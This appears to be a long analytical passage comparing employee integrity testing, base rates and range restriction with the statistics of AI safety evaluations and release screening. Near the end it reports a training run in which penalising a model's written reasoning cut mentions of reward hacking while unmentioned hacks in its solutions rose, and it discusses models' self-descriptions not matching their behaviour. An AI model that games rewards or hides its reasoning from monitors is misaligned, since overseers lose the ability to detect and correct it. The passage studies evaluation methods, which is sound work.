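m = r × t + f × (1 − t)

Solving for the true rate gives:

t = (m − f) / (r − f)

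In the example, m is 109 per million and f is 100 per million. The difference of 9 per million, divided by almost exactly 0.9, gives the true rate of 10 per million.

This correction works only if the tester knows the false-positive rate very precisely. If the false-positive rate is 100 per million but the tester believes it is 90, the corrected rate comes out at 21 per million, twice the true value, and if the tester believes it is 110, the corrected rate is negative. To estimate the false-positive rate with a standard error of about 10 percent, the tester would need around 100 false alarms, which means checking the grader on about a million replies already known to be harmless. If the grader can hardly tell good replies from bad, r − f is close to zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction then becomes unstable.

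Social media companies have the same problem when they measure how often users see forbidden content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 percent of views are violations and the labeler has a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, about half of its flags are wrong. By comparison, missing 10 percent of violations lowers the estimate by at most 10 percent. They therefore write the labeler's instructions mainly to avoid false alarms, while keeping sensitivity above a minimum. They also report that most false alarms are borderline content, so an inflated figure still gives some information about what users see.

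A grader that misses most cases causes the opposite error. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a language model checking conversations between customers and transaction agents caught only about one in five of the known types of defect. In one set of conversations it flagged nothing. Dividing the flag rate by the grader's sensitivity cannot correct that result, because zero divided by any sensitivity is still zero. A near-zero flag rate is evidence that misbehavior is rare only if tests have shown that the grader can detect that misbehavior.

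In OpenAI's work on deployment simulations, Williams and colleagues measured rates of disallowed content in real traffic from about 0.1 to 110 per 100,000 replies. Each rate includes every false alarm, so it sets an upper limit on the false-positive rate. The rate for extremist content was 0.1 per 100,000, so that grader wrongly flagged no more than about 1 harmless reply in a million, apart from sampling error. That error rate is very low, but some or all of the flagged replies could still be harmless.

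False alarms can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Williams and colleagues use the same graders before and after release, so both measured rates contain the same errors. Suppose the true rate is 1 per 100,000 in simulation and 3 per 100,000 after release. If the grader adds 10 false alarms per 100,000 each time, the measured rates are 11 and 13. The forecast then seems to be off by less than 20 percent, when it was actually off by a factor of three. Comparing the direction of change is safer, provided the grader's errors stay constant from one model to the next.

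### Screening whole models

A release decision is also a screening decision, but it applies to a whole model. Suppose a set of tests flags 80 percent of dangerous models and 5 percent of safe ones. The probability that a flagged or passed model is dangerous also depends on what share of candidate models are dangerous.

| Share of candidate models that are dangerous | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Chance that a passing model is dangerous |
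|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 17% |
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.02% |

Nobody knows which row is right. The National Research Council at least had a historical record to cite, in which the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents. AI companies have released far fewer models, and each new model may differ from earlier ones in ways that change the risk. The 80 and 5 percent figures are just as uncertain, as are the red-team success rates in Kaur's example.

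Dividing models into dangerous and safe is also artificial. All widely used models misbehave sometimes, so for most kinds of misbehavior a developer is deciding how high a rate to accept. The screening arithmetic fits better for a hidden flaw that a model either has or lacks, such as a tendency to sabotage its developer's work when it gets the chance.

The two possible mistakes also have very different costs. A developer who withholds a safe model loses revenue, and users lose a useful product for a while. Releasing a dangerous one could in the worst case kill people. If p is the chance that a flagged model is dangerous, withholding it is the better choice when:

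p × cost of a wrong release > (1 − p) × cost of a wrong withholding

In the bottom row of the table, a flagged model has only a 1.6 percent chance of being dangerous. Withholding it still makes sense if releasing a dangerous model would do more than about 62 times as much harm as withholding a safe one. Tests that fail Meehl and Rosen's standard can therefore still be worth using when the possible harm is great enough, though the same flag would not justify a delay if the only risk were rude replies.

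Vrieze uses an example from psychiatry to show that the best policy depends on how much harm is assigned to each kind of error. Suppose 1 percent of a group of patients with suicidal thoughts will take their own lives. If a missed case counts as 225 units of harm and an unnecessary hospital stay as 100, sending all the patients home is better. If the figures are 1,000 and 1, hospitalizing them all is better. Vrieze then asks whose harms should count and how anyone could measure them. The National Research Council advised against formal cost-benefit calculations for polygraph screening because the evidence for many of the inputs was too weak. Developers face the same difficulty, but they can still state which cut-off they have chosen and why, so that outsiders can judge how many dangerous models it would let through under different assumptions.

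### Second looks

The case against screening for rare acts is weaker if a flag leads only to a closer look, because a false alarm then takes five minutes of a reviewer's time instead of ending an innocent employee's career. In the grading example, a tester needs to read only the 109 flagged replies out of a million. If the reading is accurate, 9 remain, and dividing by the grader's sensitivity of 0.9 gives the true figure of 10. This takes far less work than labeling a million harmless replies to find the false-positive rate. Similarly, when the Pinterest team's figures jump unexpectedly, it sends the most influential flags to experts before accepting the change as real.

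Using several independent tests can also raise the PPV, because each positive result multiplies the odds again. Vrieze adds a second test, with 70 percent sensitivity and a 5 percent false-positive rate, in the clinic where 25 percent of patients have the disease. A patient who tests positive on both tests has a 98 percent chance of having the disease, up from 74 percent after the first.

Screening for rare acts requires more rounds of testing. In the polygraph example, a second, independent test of the same quality, given only to those who failed the first, would reduce the number of innocent people flagged from about 1,600 to about 260. An employee who failed both tests would have a 2.4 percent chance of being a spy, and one who also failed a third would have an 11 percent chance. But each test also misses a fifth of the spies who take it, so only about half of the spies would fail all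 three. The council suggested serial screening of this kind, modeled on medical diagnosis, but found no serious research on it.

The gain also depends on the tests making different mistakes. If two graders are similar language models, they may both misjudge the same borderline reply, and the second flag then adds little evidence. A person reading the reply, or a program checking whether the model deleted a file, is more likely to catch the first grader's error. Testers can also rerun the flagged prompt to see how often the bad reply comes back.

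A second look at flagged cases reduces false alarms but does not find the bad cases that the first test missed. In the grading example, one bad reply remains among the almost one million that the grader did not flag, and finding it by hand would mean reading them all.

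## Validation studies: integrity tests and misconduct at work

Most of the calculations so far assumed a test's accuracy, but researchers have measured the accuracy of integrity tests by comparing hundreds of thousands of scores with people's conduct at work. An estimated 5,000 to 6,000 American businesses used these tests in 1990, mainly to choose shop assistants and other less skilled staff, according to *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Interest in the tests had grown after a 1988 federal law banned most private employers from using polygraphs.

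### What the tests ask

Overt integrity tests contain direct questions about dishonesty. Typical questions cover how common theft is, how harshly employers should punish it and how easy it is to get away with. OTA gives the example "do you think it is stealing to take small items home from work?" Some tests also include questions about the applicant's own dishonesty. QIC-WD's *Integrity Tests*, a 2020 summary for child welfare agencies, includes an item in which applicants fill in the dollar value of the supplies they take home each month.

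Publishers disguise the purpose of personality-based tests. Applicants may have to say how often they blush, whether they make their bed, or whether they are "more sensible than adventurous". The tests are meant to predict counterproductive work behavior in general, meaning acts that harm the employer or colleagues, such as theft, violence, drug use and unexcused absence.

In *Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection*, Sackett describes a third type of integrity test, called conditional reasoning. In one sample question, applicants explain why American cars have become more reliable. They can answer that carmakers used to know less about reliability, or that carmakers used to build bad cars on purpose to sell spare parts. In theory, people prone to misconduct favor the cynical answer because they reason in ways that would justify their own behavior.

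### Predictive and concurrent studies

A concurrent study measures test scores and conduct at about the same time, for example by giving current employees the test and asking them what they have stolen, while a predictive study tests people first and waits to see how they behave. Concurrent studies are quicker, but they can make a test look much better than it is.

Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1992), in *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*, found an average validity of 0.56 for counterproductive behavior in concurrent studies and 0.36 in predictive ones. The gap was widest for overt tests when researchers measured broad misconduct from records or supervisors' ratings. Concurrent studies of employees then averaged 0.94, close to a perfect correlation, while predictive studies of applicants averaged 0.39. Ones and colleagues point out that concurrent validities serve only to estimate predictive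 ones.

AI developers can make the same mistake when two safety tests run in the same week agree. That agreement is concurrent evidence, and it may exaggerate how well either test predicts behavior after release.

### The 1993 meta-analysis

In *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993), Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt combined 665 validity coefficients from many studies, covering 576,460 data points. Their 1992 report on the same research shows that only 247 of the coefficients came from published studies or reviews. Many of the others came from test publishers, some of whom sent computer printouts that nobody had written up. About three quarters came from service industries, mostly retail.

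The average validity of integrity tests for predicting counterproductive behavior was 0.47, after corrections for imperfect measurement of the conduct and for the narrower range of scores among people already hired. But the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.37, so Ones and colleagues divided the studies by type of test, type of misconduct, source of the conduct data, study design and whether the people tested were applicants or employees.

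When all the studies were combined, theft looked slightly easier to predict than broad misconduct (0.52 against 0.45). But the studies of theft also tended to use overt tests, confessions and concurrent designs. In the studies most relevant to hiring, which tested applicants first and later measured their conduct without relying on confessions, broad misconduct was easier to predict than theft.

| Test and type of misconduct | Average corrected validity |
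|---|---|
| Overt tests, broad misconduct | 0.39 |
| Personality-based tests, broad misconduct | 0.29 |
| Overt tests, theft alone | 0.13 |

There were no comparable studies of personality-based tests and theft alone. Some researchers had expected overt tests to predict theft especially well, since their questions are about theft. Ones and colleagues suspect that the tests measure general conscientiousness instead, and that theft is only one of many ways a lack of it can show up.

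Poor records of theft could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. The corrections assumed that the measures of misconduct had a reliability of 0.69, where 1 means no random error. Ones and colleagues calculated that if the theft measures had a reliability of only 0.30, the validity for theft would rise from 0.13 to 0.20, still about half the figure for broad misconduct.

The 0.39 estimate is less certain than one would expect from the number of data points. When researchers gave overt tests to existing employees and recorded broad misconduct later, the average validity was only 0.09. Ones and colleagues could not readily explain this low figure.

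### The 2012 dispute

Nearly two decades later, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) reached a less favorable conclusion in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*. They were responding to concerns about weak methods and heavy reliance on publishers' unpublished data. They included only studies that met professional standards and related scores on integrity scales to the behavior of individual workers. Publishers and other researchers had produced similar shares of the 104 studies that remained.

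Integrity test scores had an average correlation of 0.26 with counterproductive behavior, or 0.32 after correcting for unreliable measurement of that behavior. The corrected figure depended heavily on who reported the behavior.

| Source of information about misconduct | Corrected validity |
|---|---|
| The employees themselves | 0.42 |
| Employee records | 0.15 |
| Other people | 0.11 |

The corrected validity of integrity tests for predicting job performance was 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in all other studies. This comparison does not cover misconduct, but it raises the question of whether publishers' results are too favorable in general.

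Two replies appeared in the same journal. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012), in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, objected that the new analysis used only part of the available data and counted some scales that were not integrity tests. They also criticized its corrections for range restriction and its failure to separate several study features at once, which their own earlier analysis had done. They argued that other explanations for the gap between publishers' and independent researchers' results were possible and even likely. For example, the two groups may have studied different tests or different jobs.

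The publishers responded in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (Harris, Jones and colleagues, 2012). They questioned how Van Iddekinge's team had coded some of the statistics and rejected the implication that publishers produce biased research. They also wanted the analysis to include laboratory studies, comparisons of groups known to differ in honesty, and before-and-after studies of whole workplaces.

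Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*, replied that such studies don't show whether a test predicts an individual's conduct at work. They had checked the studies they could get from the 1993 analysis and found that only about 30 percent met their standards. Some kinds of study they had excluded gave suspiciously high results, including corrected validities of up to 0.80 for studies that compared integrity tests with polygraphs.

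OTA had already described how study design can produce such figures. Some polygraph studies deliberately selected equal numbers of people who had passed and failed the polygraph, which increases the correlation. In others, applicants may have confessed more on the questionnaire because they expected a polygraph afterward. In studies comparing groups, the average scores of convicted felons and job applicants differed by as much as two standard deviations, but telling felons from applicants is much easier than telling which applicants will steal.

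Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, tried to resolve the disagreement between the two meta-analyses by comparing them on predictive studies of applicants that did not use self-reports. They concluded that exclusion rules, statistical corrections and chance differences in which studies each team had probably did not cause the disagreement. They could not find the cause because neither team had fully documented the individual results it used.

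The dispute leaves the tests' validity for broad misconduct uncertain, but it matters less for rare, serious acts, because even the more favorable analysis puts the validity for theft at 0.13. The publishers' role also remains a problem. Published and unpublished studies in the 1993 data gave almost the same results, which is some reassurance, but that comparison would miss any failed studies that publishers never shared.

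### Confessions and records

The gap between 0.42 for self-reports and 0.15 for records partly reflects errors in both measures. In a self-report study, the same person answers both the test and the questions about misconduct. Someone who admits or hides taking office supplies on the test will probably do the same in the survey. Differences in candor can therefore make the two sets of answers correlate even if the test can't predict theft.

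OTA also objects that admitting a theft is itself an honest act. If applicants confess truthfully, an employer could ask them about their past and skip the rest of the test. If they don't, their confessions are a poor standard for judging the test.

Records avoid these problems but miss acts that nobody detects. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees steal, and a test flags 60 of them along with 300 of the 900 honest employees. The correlation between the test and actual theft is 0.17. If the company catches 20 of the thieves at random, the correlation between the test and the company's records is about 0.07.

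Records can also make a test look more predictive than it is. If the test flagged all 20 of the thieves the company catches, the correlation rises to 0.19, higher than the true figure. This could happen if managers know the scores and watch the low scorers more closely, or if careless people both score worse on the test and are easier to catch. OTA noted that few studies reported whether managers knew the scores.

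Even the recorded acts may not be misconduct. One study counted mishandling cash as theft, though some employees may only have been careless. Another tested Salvation Army bell ringers and treated differences in how much they collected as evidence of stealing, but some may have stood where people gave less.

Self-reports still have some value. Ones and colleagues cite research on juvenile delinquency in which admissions correlated at about 0.50 with actual behavior. The true validity for misconduct may therefore be between the figures for self-reports and for records, but neither figure is a guaranteed limit. A study that reports only one should not settle the question.

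### Why a single theft is harder to predict than a year of lateness

Behavior totaled over many occasions is usually easier to predict than behavior on any one of them. Whether an employee comes in late on a particular Monday depends largely on traffic, illness and luck. Over a year, much of that luck averages out, so the number of late arrivals better reflects how punctual the person is.

Suppose a test has a correlation r with misconduct in any one week, and misconduct in one week has a correlation c with misconduct in any other. The test's correlation with the total over k weeks is then:

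r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × c)

If r and c are both 0.10, the test's correlation with a full year's misconduct is 0.29, almost three times its correlation with a single week's. The correlation is higher because a year's total is easier to predict, not because the test is any better. Adding up different kinds of misconduct has a similar effect if they have a common cause.

This helps explain why Sackett lists absence as more predictable than theft. An employee might be absent ten times a year but commit only one serious theft in a career, so researchers can average the absences but not the theft. Similarly, an AI model's average rate of mildly bad replies is probably easier to predict than whether it will ever commit a catastrophic act.

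Serious acts also depend on opportunities that nobody can foresee at hiring. Sackett illustrates this with a quiz about taking $20 from a friend's wallet, a cash drawer, a faulty cash machine, a salesclerk who gives too much change, or a wallet found on the street. Many people who would never take the money from a friend might keep the same $20 in extra change. In Sackett's view, the situation affects how many people misbehave, and individual differences affect which ones do.

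Some misconduct is a reaction to events at work. Sackett separates acts that people initiate out of greed or thrill-seeking from acts of revenge or release after an event that seems unfair to them. A test might identify people who take offense easily, but it can't predict whether their manager will later pass them over for promotion.

### Five studies of detected theft

OTA found five predictive studies that show how many thieves a test catches, which averages across hundreds of studies don't show. The tests' publishers carried out all five. In these studies, grocery companies, department stores and a convenience store chain hired everyone who took the test, including those who failed, and later recorded who had stolen or committed a closely related offense.

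| People tested | Caught | Caught among those who failed the test | Caught among those who passed | Share of those caught who had failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 479 | 17 (3.5%) | 6.7% | 0.4% | 16 of 17 |
| 3,790 | 91 (2.4%) | 3.4% | 1.0% | 75 of 91 |
| 527 | 33 (6.3%) | 7.9% | 2.9% | 28 of 33 |
| 61 | 6 (9.8%) | 27.3% | 6.0% | 3 of 6 |
| 801 | 21 (2.6%) | 3.3% | 2.1% | 11 of 21 |
| **All 5,658** | **168 (3.0%)** | **4.2%** | **1.4%** | **133 of 168** |

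In every study, people who failed the test were more likely to be among those caught, though the difference in the last study is small enough to be chance. With all five studies combined, people who failed were three times as likely to be caught, and the tests flagged 79 percent of the known thieves. But the tests flagged 56 percent of everyone, so picking the same number of people at random would have flagged about 56 percent of the thieves.

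Nearly 96 percent of those who failed had no recorded theft. Some may have stolen without anyone noticing, but the studies can't show how many. OTA concluded that the research was not good enough to support the claim that these tests reliably predict dishonesty at work.

The combined results correspond to a correlation of only 0.08 between failing and getting caught. As in the earlier hiring example, the correlation is low partly because getting caught was rare. In another study that OTA describes, a hotel company tested 169 applicants and hired them all. Of those who had failed, 70 percent later left, compared with 42 percent of those who had passed. Failing raised the risk of leaving by a factor of only 1.7, compared with three for getting caught in the theft studies, but the correlation was higher, at 0.26, because about half of the staff left.

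Under the bell-curve model from the previous section, a correlation of about 0.28 between test scores and an underlying tendency to get caught stealing would produce the combined theft results. This figure is rough because the five studies used different tests and pass marks. It suggests that the scores are related to that tendency, but too weakly to identify individual thieves.

These are also fairly favorable conditions for a test. Shop theft is minor compared with espionage or a violent attack, and employers caught between 2 and 10 percent of their staff stealing. An offense that one employee in 10,000 commits would probably not have occurred in any of the five studies.

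### What selection cannot do

If the employers in these five studies had hired only people who passed, the share caught stealing would have fallen from 3.0 to 1.4 percent. That reduction would be useful to a shop, but 35 of about 2,500 employees would still have been caught stealing. OPM's *Integrity/Honesty Tests*, the US government's guidance for its own recruiters, says that such tests will not eliminate theft or dishonesty. Sackett likewise bases the case for the tests on whether a tested workforce misbehaves less overall, rather than on whether each result is correct.

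How much a test harms honest applicants depends on how many people the employer would turn away anyway. OTA worried that a consistent test would wrongly reject the same honest people repeatedly, which interviews and references are less likely to do. Ones and colleagues replied to critics of false alarms that employers with more applicants than jobs have to reject honest people whatever method they use. The theft studies support this reply, because the tests turned away 55 percent of applicants with no recorded theft, and rejecting 56 percent of all applicants at random would have turned away about 56 percent of them. But the argument doesn't apply to an employer that needs to hire nearly everyone who applies.

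Sackett adds that selecting for one trait leaves an employer less room to select for others. A supermarket with two applicants for every cashier's job can hire the more honest half or the faster half, but these will rarely be the same people. An employer may gain more by selecting for skill and dealing with theft another way.

Employers can use probation to sample real conduct, but like other samples, it is least informative about rare acts. Someone who steals on average once a year has about a 22 percent chance of stealing during a three-month probation. If the employer notices one theft in five, it has about a 5 percent chance of catching that person before the probation ends.

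Supervision can reduce theft without anyone having to predict who will steal, because people may behave better when they think they are being watched. Integrity research offers only indirect evidence that this works. In one before-and-after study that OTA discusses, a company's inventory losses fell most in the first two months after it replaced polygraphs with integrity tests. Most of the staff at that time had been hired before the change, so better selection could not have caused such a sudden drop. Employees may have stolen less because they thought management was getting stricter, but a seasonal change or new managers could also explain the drop. The only such study with two control groups found no significant difference in losses among the stores.

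If an employer divides duties, for example by having one employee approve payments and another make them, a dishonest employee can't easily steal alone. If 3 percent of employees would steal given the chance, and the employer pairs them at random, both would be willing in about 0.09 percent of pairs. That is a much larger reduction than the tests achieved in the five studies, but it depends on the two people being independent. Dishonest colleagues may seek each other out, and an honest one may stop checking the other's work. None of the five theft studies compared stores that divided duties with stores that didn't, so they can't show how much of this reduction an employer would get in practice.

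## Validation studies: range restriction in hired people and released models

The five theft studies were unusual because the employers hired everyone who took the test. Most employers turn away low scorers, so they can compare scores with conduct only among the people they hired, whose scores vary less than those of all applicants. Personnel psychologists call this narrowing range restriction, and it usually makes a test look less predictive than it is. AI developers face a more extreme version of the problem because they may never release the models that do worst on their tests.

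### How selection lowers a correlation

Suppose a chart has one dot per applicant, with test scores running from left to right and later conduct from bottom to top. If the test predicts conduct fairly well, the dots form a tilted oval. Without the low scorers, the remaining dots spread just as far above and below the trend line as before, but they cover a much shorter stretch of it. They look more like a round blob than an oval, and the trend is harder to see.

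For example, suppose scores and conduct both have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.50 among all applicants. Scores then account for 0.25 of the variance in conduct (the square of 0.50), and everything else accounts for the other 0.75. If hiring halves the standard deviation of scores, the variance they account for falls to a quarter of 0.25, or 0.0625, while the other 0.75 stays the same. Scores now account for 0.0625 out of 0.8125, or 7.7 percent, so the correlation among the people hired is the square root of that, about 0.28.

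The standard correction reverses this calculation. Let r be the correlation among the people hired, R the correlation among all applicants, and U the standard deviation of all applicants' scores divided by that of the people hired:

R = (r × U) / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

If r is 0.28 and U is 2, R is 0.50. Psychologists call this formula Case II, after a 1949 book by R. L. Thorndike. It applies to direct selection, where the employer hires people on this test alone. If scores also follow a bell curve and the employer hires from the top down, a true correlation of 0.50 shrinks as follows.

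| Share of applicants hired | Standard deviation of scores among those hired | Correlation among those hired |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 27% | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.23 |

### Why the correction is doubtful in the tail

The formula extends the pattern among the people hired to the people rejected. It assumes that the trend is a straight line and that conduct varies around the line by the same amount at every score. Both assumptions may be reasonable for ordinary job performance, but they are doubtful for serious misconduct.

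Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job. Of the 100 with the lowest scores, 20 would steal. Of the other 900, only 9 would, and among them theft is unrelated to score. The correlation between being in the bottom group and stealing is 0.34, so the test is quite useful. If the employer hires only the 900, the test keeps out 20 of the 29 people who would steal, but the correlation between score and theft among those hired is zero. Because the formula multiplies r by U, a correlation of zero stays at zero however much selection has narrowed the scores, and the employer would wrongly conclude that the test is worthless.

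The assumption of constant scatter also fails for rare acts. If everyone in a group steals at random moments, averaging 0.01 thefts a year, the variance of their yearly theft counts is 0.01. If they average one theft a year, the variance is 1. Yearly theft counts therefore vary much more among risky people than among safe people.

The same problem arises in Allred's artificial data set D, where high scorers all performed well and low scorers ranged from very bad to very good. An employer who hired only the high scorers and applied the formula would expect low scorers to stay as close to the trend line as high scorers do. The employer could not tell from data on the people hired that some rejected applicants would have performed very badly.

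### The dispute over how much to correct

Employers rarely hire on one test alone. Current employees whom researchers test were hired through interviews, references and managers' impressions. That selection narrows the range of their test scores only to the extent that it favored people who would score well on the test. Suppose an employer hired the top tenth of applicants by interview rating, and those ratings correlate at 0.50 with scores on an integrity test. The spread of integrity scores would be only about 11 percent smaller among the people hired than among all applicants, compared with 59 percent smaller if the employer had hired on the integrity test itself.

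This difference started a dispute about how well hiring tests work. Most studies don't report how much selection narrowed the scores, so meta-analysts used to correct them using the average narrowing from the studies that do. Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 and 2023 that these corrections were too large. The average came mostly from predictive studies, which can compare applicants' scores with those of the people hired. But about 80 percent of the studies were concurrent, and selection had probably narrowed the scores in those much less.

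Overestimating how much selection narrowed the spread of scores can greatly inflate the corrected correlation. If a study of current employees finds a correlation of 0.28 and selection reduced the spread of their scores by 10 percent, the corrected correlation is 0.31. A researcher who assumes that selection halved the spread will report 0.50.

Sackett and colleagues recalculated the average validity of common hiring methods for predicting overall job performance and compared their results with a 1998 summary that thousands of papers had cited.

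| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Standard deviation of revised estimate across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Questionnaires about life history | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Integrity tests | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

Some of these changes came from newer data instead of smaller corrections. For cognitive ability, a later analysis of studies from this century lowered the estimate again, to 0.23. Sackett and colleagues also report that some practitioners were relieved, because they had never matched the older figures in their own studies. This is only anecdotal support for the lower estimates.

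Integrity tests have an average validity of 0.31, but the standard deviation implies that the true validity lies between about 0.05 and 0.57 in eight settings out of ten, with the rest split evenly above and below that range. An employer who relies on the average could end up with a test that predicts almost nothing.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, objected to leaving concurrent studies uncorrected for range restriction. They argued that whatever employers used to choose people could plausibly correlate as highly as 0.90 with the test under study, and that hiring 30 percent of applicants or fewer is not extreme. Under those conditions, selection narrows the range of scores a good deal, even among current employees. They also argued that Sackett's team underestimated the narrowing because it used a correction method called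 Case IV.

Sackett and colleagues accept that such cases exist but think it implausible that they are typical of the studies in the meta-analyses. They advise researchers without good data on the narrowing to make no correction and to tell clients that the validity is probably an underestimate. This seems sensible for a single study, but the average of many uncorrected figures will be somewhat too low. Better formulas are unlikely to resolve the disagreement, because the old studies often don't record how the employees got their jobs. Case IV was meant for this situation, but *Revisiting Case IV* points out that it depends on an untestable assumption about how the unmeasured basis for hiring relates to performance.

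For rare misconduct, the dispute makes only a moderate difference. In the earlier example, an employer rejected the worst-scoring tenth of applicants to avoid 100 serious offenders. Nobody has shown that the validities for job performance also hold for a tendency to commit serious offenses. If they did, the employer would miss most of the 100 either way, catching about 42 at a validity of 0.41 and about 32 at 0.31.

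### Models that nobody released

When a model fails its safety tests, the developer usually retrains or abandons it, and the public never finds out how it would have behaved. Suppose a developer tests 20 candidate models, releases the ten that pass, and records no serious incidents with those ten. The test may have kept out ten dangerous models, or it may have made no difference because none of the 20 was dangerous. The record would be the same in both cases, and no statistical correction can show which one occurred.

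To correct for range restriction, researchers would also need the scores of rejected models, which developers generally don't publish. It is unclear how much selection narrows the scores. Release decisions depend on capability, cost and competition as well as safety, and companies have different standards, so released models may still vary widely on any one benchmark.

Some of the narrowing comes from the tests themselves. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports substantial ceiling effects, with many models scoring close to the maximum. Two models with failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million could both pass all 500 prompts in a benchmark, and their scores then couldn't be used to predict which would do more harm.

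A bigger obstacle is that recorded serious harm barely varies between models. If no model in a study has caused a catastrophe, the criterion has a standard deviation of zero and the validity coefficient is undefined. If one model out of 25 has, the coefficient depends entirely on that model's test score. It is about 0.41 if the score was two standard deviations worse than average, and zero if the score was average. A single misjudged incident report could completely change the coefficient.

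Milder misbehavior is common enough to vary, but a validity measured on it may not carry over to catastrophic acts.

### Training against the measure

Range restriction makes the relation between test scores and behavior look weaker than it is, whereas training a model to do well on a test can change the relation itself.

Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model and picks the one with the best safety score. On average, the winning score will be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If scores correlate at 0.50 with safe conduct, the winner's conduct will be about 0.93 standard deviations better than that of a typical version. The score exaggerates how good the winner is, but the relationship between score and conduct hasn't changed. If the developer instead trains a model on the test, the score may rise by the same amount while conduct improves a lot, a little or not at all,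 and the developer can no longer use the old correlation to predict which.

Google has described a case where a measure of misbehavior improved while the misbehavior got worse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. One such sign is a plan for reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that earns a high score in training without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

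- Words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in the solutions.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

Judged by its reasoning, the model would have seemed much improved. But if those features of the solutions track the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The evidence comes from one small run, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a full-sized model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

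No range restriction formula can correct this damage, because the predictor and the criterion moved in opposite directions. A developer can look for it by keeping some tests out of training. If retraining cuts failures from 5 percent to 0.1 percent on the test used in training, but only from 5 percent to 3 percent on a test kept out, most of the improvement is specific to the first test. The check becomes less informative if the developer keeps retraining until the model also passes the second test, because the developer is then training against both.

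### Questionnaires and behavior across models

A few studies, most of them using questionnaires, have compared many released models to see whether an easily collected measure predicts behavior. According to Kocielnik and colleagues, Han and colleagues found in 2025 that models answered personality questionnaires coherently, but that these answers did not predict the models' choices in behavioral tasks.

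One possible explanation was that the questionnaires measured human traits, such as extraversion, that don't fit language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 questions about things language models are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each question 30 times. Their answers were very consistent, and Contreras used them to score each model on five traits.

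Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to 20 everyday prompts. Human raters scored a sample of 300 replies on the same five traits, and a panel of three language models scored all 2,500. The average correlation between a model's description of itself and the human ratings was 0.09, with a 95 percent confidence interval of -0.07 to 0.18.

The result was best for verbosity, at 0.40, though with only 25 models even that could be due to chance. For guardedness (how cautious a model is and how readily it refuses), it was -0.14. Guardedness is the trait closest to safety, and people rated it more reliably than any other trait, so the raters did see real differences between models, but the models' self-descriptions didn't match those differences. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it as far more guarded.

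Range restriction probably doesn't explain these results. Even if selection had halved the spread of the models' self-descriptions, the standard correction would raise the average correlation only from 0.09 to 0.18, and it would make the correlation for guardedness more negative. Errors in the human ratings may explain much of the shortfall for verbosity, but not for the other four traits. Contreras calculated that such errors would limit the correlations to between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait. The correlation for verbosity was 71 percent of its limit, while those for the other four traits stayed near zero even after correction.

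Contreras also found that models' questionnaire answers about their own responsiveness, meaning how well they adapt to and engage with the user, correlated at 0.53 with language models' ratings but only at 0.18 with people's ratings. A developer who relied on the automated graders alone would have thought the questionnaire worked. The cause of the difference is uncertain, but the risk resembles one in integrity research, where the test and the record of misconduct both came from the same person's answers.

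The average correlation of 0.40 that Kocielnik and colleagues found within a single conversation describes differences within each model, not between models. They ran each model about 54 times with different settings and instructions, and checked whether runs with higher self-ratings also showed more of the behavior. The correlation was 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for risk-taking. For implicit bias, the best-matched question correlated at -0.59, so runs with a stronger stated intention to avoid stereotypes tended to produce more stereotyped answers.

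The overall correlation also differed greatly between models. It was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and -0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model from the same company. A questionnaire that works on one model may therefore be misleading on another.

When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, answers were still related to behavior mainly where the behavior was stable. Implicit bias barely changed between conversations, honesty was partly stable, and sycophancy was not stable at all. Kocielnik and colleagues think that training determines the stable behavior, while the immediate conversation largely determines sycophancy. If so, a questionnaire given beforehand could not predict sycophancy well unless it also covered the conversations in which sycophancy will occur.

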